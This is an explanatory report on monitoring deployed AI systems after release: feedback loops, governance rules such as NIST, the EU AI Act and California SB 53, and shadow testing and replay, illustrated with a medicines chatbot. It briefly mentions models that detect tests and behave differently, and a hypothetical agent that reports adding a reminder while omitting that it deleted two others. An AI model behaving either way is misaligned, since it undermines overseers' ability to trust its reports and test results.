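# Continuous measurement and feedback in AI risk governance, with shadow testing and replay of deployed systems

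## What it means to keep measuring a deployed AI system

Continuous measurement of an AI system means checking how the system behaves for as long as people use it, with a procedure consistent enough to compare results from month to month. Developers test their systems before release, but under conditions they chose, and a system in use encounters people, questions and other software that no tester anticipated. Measurement after release shows how the system's behavior in use differs from its behavior in those tests. It becomes part of risk governance only when the results can change what the developer does, so the subject includes both how to measure and how to use the results in decisions.

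### One update to a chatbot

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that several million people use for everyday questions, many of them about medicines, and is preparing an update. The chatbot is built around a model, a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a product into six stages, the first three of which produce the model. The company first collects and cleans its data. It then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. Next, it refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones.

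In the fourth stage, engineers turn one or more models into a system by adding the other components the product needs, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. The distinction matters for measurement because a company can change how a system behaves without changing the model, for example by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

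Each user message or assistant reply in a conversation is a turn. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before replying. The model may also make a tool call, which is a request to another program, for example to search the web or add a reminder to the user's calendar. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many such steps with little or no human oversight.

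Before release, the company runs the update, now called the candidate model, through several thousand prepared conversations while the deployed model continues to serve users. A grader, which can be a person but at this scale is more often another model, labels each answer as showing a given fault or not. Suppose the fault is leaving out a warning about two medicines that should not be taken together, and the grader finds it in 2 of every 100 answers about medicines. The company judges that rate acceptable and reports it in a system card, a public document describing the system, its tests and its safeguards. It then releases the update to a small share of users, and a week later to everyone. From the start of this release, the company logs messages, replies and tool calls, as far as its privacy rules allow. These logs provide the data for most measurement after release, including shadow testing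 and replay, which run another system on the same inputs.

### Monitoring and its neighbours

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system after it enters at least partial working use. This definition follows *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "At least partial" covers cases like the chatbot's first week, when only a few users had the update. Bengio and colleagues define the term more broadly, to include the improvements that developers make in response. The narrower definition usefully separates measuring from acting, since a company can easily do the first without the second.

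Continuous measurement is post-deployment monitoring that a company repeats using a fixed procedure, either on a schedule or on every interaction. Keeping the procedure fixed lets the company compare results over time. If it replaces its grader in June and the fault rate rises that month, nobody can tell whether the chatbot got worse or the new grader is stricter.

A one-off evaluation gives a single reading, such as the figure of 2 in 100. That figure would become the first point of a continuous measurement if the company kept running similar conversations through the same grader. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard or policy. An auditor might confirm that the company ran every check it had promised, without grading any answers. Incident reporting starts from a case in which something went wrong, such as a user who fell ill after taking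 two medicines together. It can expose a fault that no test looked for, but it doesn't give a rate, because ten reports could come from a thousand conversations or from ten million.

Uptime monitoring is the oldest of these practices and the easiest to mistake for measurement of the AI. It tracks whether the service is available, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. Rao and colleagues classify it as "operational" monitoring and use a separate category, "functionality", for whether the system still works as intended.

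### Normal uptime, worse answers

Three weeks after the release, an engineer at the chatbot company adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The chatbot shortens its answers partly by dropping warnings, and the share of faulty answers about medicines rises from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100. Anyone who had only the uptime figures would call the change a success. The service stays available 99.98 per cent of the time, and response times improve because short answers take less time to write. The error rate does not change, because a reply without a warning still counts as valid.

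*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes a general property of systems that learn from data: they can stay available and return technically valid responses while quality, fairness or safety deteriorates. Such failures are silent in that they produce no software error.

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic went through something close to the imagined case. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints about its programming assistant to three changes in the product around the model. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to shorten delays that made the screen seem frozen. Later that month it shipped a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every further turn.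 In April it added a length limit to the system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality from the length limit, but after the complaints the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 per cent drop. The interface through which other software calls the model was unaffected throughout. The account is the company's own, though most of it is an admission. The case is also a partial exception to the rule about uptime figures. The idle-session bug made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits early. An operational figure was therefore a sign that something was wrong, but it did not show that the assistant's answers had become forgetful.

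The boundary between the two kinds of monitoring has begun to shift in practice. Online services normally use status pages to announce outages, but in September 2025 Anthropic opened an incident on its status page titled *Model output quality*.

### What "continuous" means

In risk management, "continuous" measurement has long meant measuring often enough to support decisions about risk, which need not mean measuring without pause. Radack (2011) explains the term this way in *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security*, a NIST bulletin for US federal agencies. The right frequency therefore depends on the decision. A monthly check is too slow to catch a missing warning that could hurt somebody today, but it might be enough for a gradual change in a chatbot's tone. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, likewise calls for organisations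 to set their own review frequency. Naveed and colleagues found scheduled, real-time and mixed arrangements in use. They did not rank these by maturity, because the right choice depends on how soon evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what checking costs and how much judgement it takes.

Three companies could all claim continuous measurement and mean different things. One runs a grader on every interaction. Only this arrangement can stop a bad answer before the user reads it, and it catches rare faults that a sample would miss. But the grader has to be fast and cheap to run, which usually makes it cruder, and if it scores answers one at a time, it cannot detect harm that builds up across a conversation. A user may ask about a different medicine each day for a week, receive seven acceptable answers, and end up with a dangerous combination.

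Another company grades a daily sample of, say, 1,000 answers about medicines. With so few answers to check, it can use a slower grader or a pharmacist. The jump from 2 to 6 faulty answers in 100 would be plain, because the number in the sample would rise from about 20 to about 60. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear in only about one day's sample in ten. Averages also hide faults concentrated among a few people. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Yet roughly 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, the programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely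 to be sent there again.

The third company holds a yearly review, which gives experts time to study outcomes and ask whether the daily questions are still the right ones. Such a review can miss whatever happens between reviews. The misrouting began on 5 August and the fix went out on 4 September, so a yearly test of the system as it stood that day would probably have missed the fault. But a yearly review can catch drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or effects, which can be too slow to show up in a daily comparison. A fault rate that climbs by 0.02 percentage points a day looks almost the same from one day to the next, but rises by about seven points in a year.

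Running a check more often does not catch failures in cases the check leaves out. After the failures of 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, but in spring 2026 its evaluations still did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting. The idle-session bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it.

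### The parts of a feedback loop

Engineers use "feedback loop" for any process whose outputs return as inputs. Such loops can be harmful, as when a model's recommendations shape the data used to train its successor. In risk governance, the term is more useful if it refers only to processes in which a measurement changes a decision, a safeguard or a later test, and someone then measures the effect of that change.

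For the chatbot, the path has five parts. First, the company measures the error rate and finds 6 faulty answers in 100 in the daily sample. Second, it compares this with the rate it expected, which was the 2 in 100 measured before release. Without that earlier figure, it could not tell whether 6 was unusual. Third, it decides whether the difference calls for a response, and which one. Fourth, it acts by removing the line that asked for short answers. Fifth, it measures again. If the next samples return to about 2 in 100, the company has some reason to think that the line was the cause. If they stay at 6, the cause was something else.

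Without the last three parts, the company still has its daily sample and a dashboard on which a line climbs from 2 to 6 and stays there. The engineers assume that the safety team watches the chart, while the safety team is waiting for an engineer to raise an alarm. Measurement is continuous, but users keep receiving answers without warnings. Naveed and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting a problem from responding to it. They split monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond) and count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change, so an alert alone does not qualify. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, written for information security, also lists analysis of the output and a response to it among the outcomes of monitoring. This gap between detection and response exists in AI too. At workshops that NIST held in 2025,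 one participant found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly. One remedy is a trigger, a result fixed in advance that obliges a named person to review, restrict, pause or withdraw the system.

A feedback loop can also fail between receiving a signal and finding its cause. When complaints about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, Anthropic had the reports but did not immediately connect them to a routine change it had made that day in how it distributed traffic across its servers. Sometimes a developer also cannot check whether a fix worked. Anthropic suspected another bug in Claude Sonnet 4, could not reproduce it, and reversed the relevant change as a precaution. That decision was defensible, but without a recorded failure to compare against, no later measurement could show whether it had helped.

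A team can act on a finding in a day by restoring a system prompt, or more slowly by changing the next version of the product. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that monitoring findings must feed into the requirements, training and evaluation priorities of the next iteration. For the chatbot, that would mean expanding the pre-release tests to include conversations in which users ask for brief answers about medicines. In the paper's division of work for health care, the developer tracks drift and stability, while the organisation that adopts the product monitors safety in use. A finding may therefore have to pass from one organisation to the other before anybody can act on it.

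### From software operations to generative systems

Software companies monitored their products long before adding AI to them. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, the field was converging on DevOps, a way of working that builds automated testing and monitoring into every stage of writing, releasing and running software. DevOps suits programs whose correct behaviour an engineer can write down, such as a payment system in which each payment either goes through or returns an error.

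Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, extended the method to models that make predictions. For example, a bank's model that scores card payments for fraud can become less accurate with no change to its code, because fraudsters change their habits. Its operators therefore compare incoming data with the training data to look for drift. Some weeks later, the bank learns which payments were fraudulent. It can then calculate how often the model was right and retrain it if necessary.

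Much of what this method relies on is missing for generative systems, such as chatbots that write free text. For most conversations, there is no correct answer to compare with the reply weeks later, and many different replies to one question can be good. The same question can also produce different replies, so a single good one proves little. Drift in the inputs can still be measured but is harder to interpret. A surge of questions about a new medicine shows that users have changed, but not whether the replies are any worse. Agents add a further difficulty because a satisfactory final message can conceal the steps that led to it. For example, a chatbot may truthfully report that it added a reminder to the calendar without mentioning that it deleted two others to make room.

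Vendors and researchers have responded with LLMOps and AgentOps, which are operations practices for large language models and agents. The characteristic new tool is a model used as a grader. Naveed and colleagues found that such graders are prominent in the monitoring of generative systems, alongside older methods such as thresholds. *RAGOps* (2025), a paper on systems that look up documents before answering, also calls for observability, which means keeping records detailed enough for engineers to investigate a failure that nobody had defined a metric for.

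Practice is some way behind. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of outputs in live use beyond tracking error rates and response times. The imagined chatbot company was in the same position when it noticed nothing. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes current methods as largely static, with manually set thresholds and periodic evaluations. There is also little evidence that the newer tools work. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it on a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside the academic literature, much of it from companies that sell monitoring products.

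## Why governance frameworks ask for measurement after release

The argument for measuring an AI system after release has four premises: test conditions differ from conditions in use; a system's outputs vary even when its input stays the same; models, tools, users and uses change after release; and what a developer learns after release can still change its decisions. If all four hold, a developer that stops measuring on release day gives up information it could have acted on. Some premises are stronger than others, though, and most fail for some systems.

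### Testing the premises

Users' inputs differ from the ones testers choose. The imagined chatbot company prepared several thousand test conversations, most of them tidy, but its users misspell the names of medicines, ask three things at once and return to a conversation a day later. Anthropic's length limit likewise passed weeks of internal tests before its effect on quality came to light. Some models also detect tests and may behave differently in them, a problem called evaluation awareness. For dangerous abilities, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better techniques and surrounding software may later draw out more.

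The gap between tests and use varies by system, and developers can narrow it. NIST's framework calls for them to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results generalise. The remaining gap may be small for a camera that sorts bottles on one factory's conveyor belt, but nobody can list in advance all the uses of a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

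Variation in outputs is, on its own, a reason for more testing before release. Suppose the chatbot leaves out a warning in one of every 50 replies to a particular question. A tester who asks that question once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing a good answer, and if 10,000 users then ask it, about 200 will get a bad one. A tester who asks it 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. But there are far too many possible questions to ask each one 200 times before release, so variation is also a reason to measure afterwards.

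A developer controls only some of the sources of change after release. Even if it leaves the model and system prompt alone, the world around the system changes. If a regulator withdraws a medicine in May, a chatbot that still recommends it in June has become worse, although its software is the same. Users also find new purposes for a product, and people who want to defeat its safeguards share the phrasings that work.

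Whether findings can still alter decisions depends most on how the developer released the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restore an earlier version within hours, but one that has published the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. It can still use its measurements to inform a warning or the next release. Findings also can't alter decisions if nobody has the authority to act on them, so NIST asks organisations to assign responsibility for replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use.

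Records are useful even when no decision is pending. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the text of the EU code of practice for the most advanced models, notes that the information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and that a developer may have lost or overwritten it by the time it hears of the incident. A company that starts logging after the first complaint may therefore never find the cause.

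Together the premises show that measurement can be useful, but not how much of it a developer should do. A rough rule compares costs with benefits. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the probability that it finds a fault nobody knew about, and *h* the value of the harm that acting on the finding would avoid. The check is worth making if

*p* × *h* > *c*.

A daily check that costs $300 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a fault is worthwhile if finding the fault avoids more than $300,000 of harm. Unfamiliar inputs and frequent changes raise the chance of finding one. If nobody can act on the result, the check avoids almost no harm, and even a cheap check is a waste. The rule is crude, since nobody knows the chance of finding a fault in advance and some harms have no agreed price, but it explains why a bottle-sorting camera and a medical chatbot need different amounts of monitoring.

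### Harm that monitoring finds too late

Releasing an update to a small share of users first can limit the harm that occurs before monitoring detects it. Suppose users of the chatbot ask 100,000 questions about medicines a day, and an update raises the share of faulty answers from 2 to 6 per cent. If everyone gets the update at once, users receive 4,000 additional faulty answers on the first day. If only 1 per cent of users get it at first, they receive about 40, and their 1,000 answers are still enough to show the increase. The EU code's examples of safety measures include this kind of staged access, expanded gradually on the basis of monitoring.

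Replay lets a company do part of the measurement before release, by running the candidate model on recorded conversations without sending its answers to anyone. Neither method resolves the objection completely. The first group of users may be too small for a rare failure to appear, and recorded conversations come from people who were talking to a different model. Detecting a failure after release is also too late if a single failure could be a disaster. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from one incident. For harms of that size, developers have to rely mainly on tests and safeguards in place before release.

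### Monitoring as an excuse

A promise to monitor can also make it easier to release a system too early. A company with a doubtful test result and an approaching launch date may decide to release the system and monitor it closely. This is a good reason to distrust some promises, but it is an objection to monitoring only where monitoring replaces a standard that the system must meet before release. Under the EU code, developers proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and they monitor the system as well. OpenAI's framework similarly allows deployment only if the remaining risk is acceptable, after further safeguards if necessary.

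The objection has force in one part of the same framework. OpenAI sets out tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It sets out none for harmful manipulation, such as running influence campaigns, and calls its approach there exploratory. The company thinks measures such as post-deployment monitoring may address these risks better than evaluations before release. This view has some merit, because an influence campaign may involve many accounts over several weeks, and no single answer in a test would reveal it. But without a threshold, it is hard to see which test result on manipulation would lead OpenAI to hold a model back.

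### A precedent in banking

American banks have long had to think about models that go wrong in use, such as those that score loan applications. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Writers on AI still often cite it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026.

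The new text keeps the idea that checking continues after a model enters use. It covers validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what later happened. It also keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes as critical analysis, from a model's development through its ongoing monitoring, by objective experts who can bring about changes. Both the analysis and the power to bring about changes matter, because the feedback loop is incomplete if the experts can't act on what they find.

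The guidance is a limited precedent for AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, will be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on those systems. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

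### Measuring, publishing and reporting

Rules for AI contain three duties that are easy to confuse. A duty to measure requires someone to find out how a system behaves in use. A duty to publish requires a company to make public its plan or framework for managing risk, which might not include measurement. A duty to report an incident requires the company to tell an authority about a particular event.

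Only a duty to measure gives a company a reason to look for problems, because it can meet a duty to publish a plan or report incidents while measuring almost nothing. Its plan can promise little. Deadlines for incident reports usually run from when the company learns of the event, so a company that never looks has fewer incidents to report and more time to report them.

### NIST and ISO

NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, organisations should test systems before deployment and regularly during operation, monitor how they function and behave in production, and track unanticipated risks as well as known ones. They should also document the risks they cannot or will not measure, and check whether their metrics still work. Under Manage, organisations should have a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers users' reports,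 appeals, incident response and decommissioning. They should also tell affected communities about incidents and errors.

All of this is voluntary, and NIST does not present it as a checklist. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in part because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing the references to misinformation could matter for monitoring, since misinformation is an effect an organisation might otherwise track.

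ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. As in older management standards, the organisation decides what to monitor and measure, how and when, and then evaluates the results. It also holds internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. Adopting the standard is voluntary, but an outside body can certify that an organisation conforms to it. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process for choosing and reviewing its measurements, but it does not show that, for example, a chatbot's answers about medicines are good.

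### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to measure. It applies to providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, meaning the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education and law enforcement (listed in Annex III) and safety components of products that other EU laws regulate (listed in Annex I). The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, which leaves room for the weighing described above. The article doesn't specify how often to measure or which metrics to use.

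The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those rules moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the monitoring duty in Article 72. Under the interpretation in Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the amendment brought that duty forward to 2 August 2026 for many of the Annex I products.

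The duty may have little effect until the later dates, because providers must check continued compliance with Chapter III requirements that do not yet apply. The Omnibus also exempts systems that reach the market before the Chapter III dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Together, these provisions seem to leave a private provider with a system on the market today little to do under Article 72, though a court or the Commission may eventually read them differently.

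This exemption conflicts with one of the premises. A tool that ranks job applicants might reach the market in November 2027 and never change. Over the next three years, employers might begin using it in other countries and for jobs nobody tested it on. The tool would remain exempt because its design is the same, even though monitoring is meant to catch this kind of change in use.

The Omnibus also loosened the rules for the monitoring plan that each provider must write. The earlier wording required the Commission to set detailed rules for a template by 2 February 2026. The new wording gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a voluntary template. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* prints the two versions side by side. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. However, two providers of similar systems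 may then measure different things, and nobody will be able to compare their results.

Incident reporting is a separate duty. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if a person has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If Anthropic's precautionary reversal of a suspect change had involved a serious incident in a high-risk system, the company might have had to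 notify an authority first.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, which can serve many products, come under another part of the Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The chairs of the drafting group for the EU code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to between five and 15 companies. The code offers these companies one way to meet their binding duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

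Companies that sign the code commit to assessing systemic risks continuously. They run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they define themselves, such as a date, an amount of training or a wider release. (These points mark when to measure and are not triggers in the stricter sense introduced earlier.) Companies also monitor the model after release to learn about its capabilities, tendencies and effects. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the code lists possible methods, including user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. If a company builds its own products on the model, its monitoring must cover how the model behaves in them.

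The code goes beyond the other frameworks in two ways. First, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators may publish what they find, and the company can normally delay them by no more than 30 business days. Second, the code connects measurement to decisions. If a company finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, it must take measures before it proceeds, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. When it judges whether risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. A company can only know that if it compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

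### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and mainly imposes duties to publish and report. Large developers of frontier models, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not prescribe a programme for measuring how a deployed model behaves, but developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so a commitment in the framework to monitor a model is enforceable.

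New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar pattern, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can determine whether a developer did the monitoring it promised, but may have little to check if the developer promised none.

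### Company frameworks

The wording of companies' frameworks matters because California enforces what they publish. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU code, and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework describes classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations after launch. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the risk report on each of its most capable models covered by the EU Act, and reviews the governance framework at least every 12 months.

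OpenAI commits to less in other passages. It "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risks have changed. At the six-monthly check, it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI does acknowledge elsewhere in the framework that a change in use can raise risk and call for an update, but someone first has to notice the change. The framework sets no frequency for measuring behaviour in use, so a regulator would struggle to show that OpenAI had measured too rarely.

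Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version), the company publishes risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without adequate safeguards. The company tests its models at intervals and sets an alert threshold below each level, so that it gets a warning before a model could cross the level between two tests. This is a sensible way to choose how often to test, but the tests measure what a model is able to do, and a model with unchanged abilities can still begin to give worse answers about medicines.

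NIST's framework and the two EU texts do not set a maximum misbehaviour rate for deployed systems or a minimum frequency for measuring their behaviour in use. The table compares what each document requires.

| Framework | Who must act | What they measure or disclose | How often | Who sees the result | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Organisations that adopt it | Behaviour in production; known and emerging risks | Regularly, at intervals they choose | The organisation; affected communities learn of incidents | No |
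| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Whatever they decide they need to monitor | Planned intervals | Management and any certifying body | Only through certification or contract |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and continued compliance; serious incidents | Throughout the system's life; incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider; authorities receive incident reports | Yes, but with little practical effect before December 2027 |
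| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | Capabilities, tendencies and effects | Continuously, with tests at points they define | The EU's AI Office and independent evaluators | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published framework; critical incidents | Yearly review; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | Yes |
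| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published framework; critical incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit | Yearly from 2028 | The auditor, at least | From January 2027 |
| OpenAI's governance framework | OpenAI | Misuse, incidents and changes in risk | No fixed interval; six-monthly check of risk reports | The company and regulators; some results in system cards | Own policy, enforceable through SB 53 |
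| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Risks from its models | Every three to six months | The public, through risk reports | Own policy |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities | At intervals it chooses | The company, with summaries published for some models | Own policy |

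## Shadow testing, replay and live trials compared

Governance frameworks mostly let developers choose how to measure a system. A company that wants to know how a candidate model would behave with real users can choose from five kinds of test. The tests differ in who could be harmed while they run and in whether the company sees how anyone reacts to the candidate.

### Five kinds of test

In shadow testing, a company runs a second system on copies of live inputs, but users see only the deployed system's outputs. For example, when somebody asks the medicines chatbot a question, the second system receives it too. The company can log the second system's responses for comparison or discard them, according to *Shadow tests*, a guide from Amazon Web Services.

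Replay runs a system on previously recorded real inputs, and nobody receives its outputs. The company might have the candidate answer last month's questions overnight, then do the same with two other candidates. But conditions may have changed since the inputs were recorded. A candidate that searches the web during a shadow test finds much the same pages as the deployed model, but in a replay a month later it may find a safety notice published since then.

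Backtesting compares a system's outputs on past inputs with outcomes that have since become known. A bank can run a new fraud model on last year's card payments and count how many of the fraudulent ones it would have flagged. This works because the new model's score does not affect whether a payment was fraudulent.

A canary release applies a change to a small part of a service for a limited time, after which the company decides whether to continue. The company has to keep the canary's figures separate from those for the rest of the service. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20 per cent of its requests but handles only 5 per cent of traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1 per cent, which might be mistaken for ordinary noise.

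A randomised live trial assigns users to the old or the new system at random and compares what happens to the two groups. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and a canary is a small randomised trial if the company picks its users at random. If the company starts with volunteers instead, they may differ from other users in ways that distort the result. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this problem with two treatments for kidney stones. Overall, the less invasive treatment succeeded in 83 per cent of patients and open surgery in 78 per cent. But surgery did better on both small stones (93 per cent against 87) and large ones (73 against 69). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who were more likely to recover anyway.

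| Test | Who is exposed to risk | What the company observes | What question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow testing | No user, provided the second system cannot act | Both systems' outputs on the same live inputs | What would the candidate do with today's inputs, under today's conditions? |
| Replay | No user | The candidate's outputs on past inputs | What would the candidate have done with inputs that another system received? |
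| Backtesting | No user | Outputs beside known outcomes | How often would the system have been right? |
| Canary release | A few users, for a short time | Faults and reactions in that group | Is the change bad enough to stop? |
| Randomised live trial | Everyone assigned to the new system | Differences between comparable groups | What effect does the change have on people? |

A system can do well in one of these tests and fail the next. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, built a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a kidney needing surgery above one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 on past cases, but only 0.50 when the team ran it on new patients for several months without showing its predictions to the doctors. The main cause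 was the file format. The training images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85. A backtest could not have revealed this problem, because the old images were all in the old format.

Names for these tests vary. "Silent trial" is the medical term for a shadow test, Google uses the term "traffic teeing", and Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* lists "shadow deployment" and "shadowing traffic" as synonyms. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) treats copying live traffic and replaying captured traffic as a single practice. "Shadow replay" may therefore mean either, so a reader who sees it in a system card needs to check whether the second system ran alongside the live one or afterwards.

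### The counterfactual question

Replay and shadow testing both address the counterfactual question of how a system would have behaved on inputs that another system received. Bottou and colleagues formalized this question in their 2013 study of advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They ask how a system would have performed if a different model had been in place while the data were collected. In the advertising case they add the condition "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The question has a definite answer even though no company could change its advertising without anyone reacting, but that answer leaves out the effects of those reactions.

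Replay can show the effect of a change only if the analyst knows every causal step between the change and the measurement. This is easy with a program that labels photographs, because the analyst can run a new program on the old photographs and compare its labels with the correct ones.

For a chatbot, the condition holds for exactly one reply. A conversation prefix is a recorded conversation cut off after a user message. The company can run both the candidate, which writes the next reply, and the grader, which labels it. The reply after that depends on how the user responds to the candidate's reply. Nobody can rerun the user because, as Bottou and colleagues note, we don't know enough about how users work.

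### When the user is answering somebody else

Suppose a user asks the chatbot what dose of ibuprofen to take for a sore back. The deployed model asks whether the user takes any other medicines. The user replies, "Yes, warfarin," and the model warns that the two together can cause serious bleeding. The company then replays this conversation with a candidate model, which answers the first message with only the usual dose.

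The user's recorded second message answers a question that the deployed model asked but the candidate didn't. The company can replay the conversation in two ways, and both give misleading results. If it leaves the deployed model's question in the history, the candidate sees a sensible conversation, notices the warfarin and gives the warning. If it inserts the candidate's own first reply instead, "Yes, warfarin" makes little sense after a statement about doses, but the candidate probably still recognises the drug and gives the warning. Either way, the grader finds nothing wrong with the second reply. But if the user had been talking to the candidate, they might have read the dose, closed the window and taken the ibuprofen without seeing a warning.

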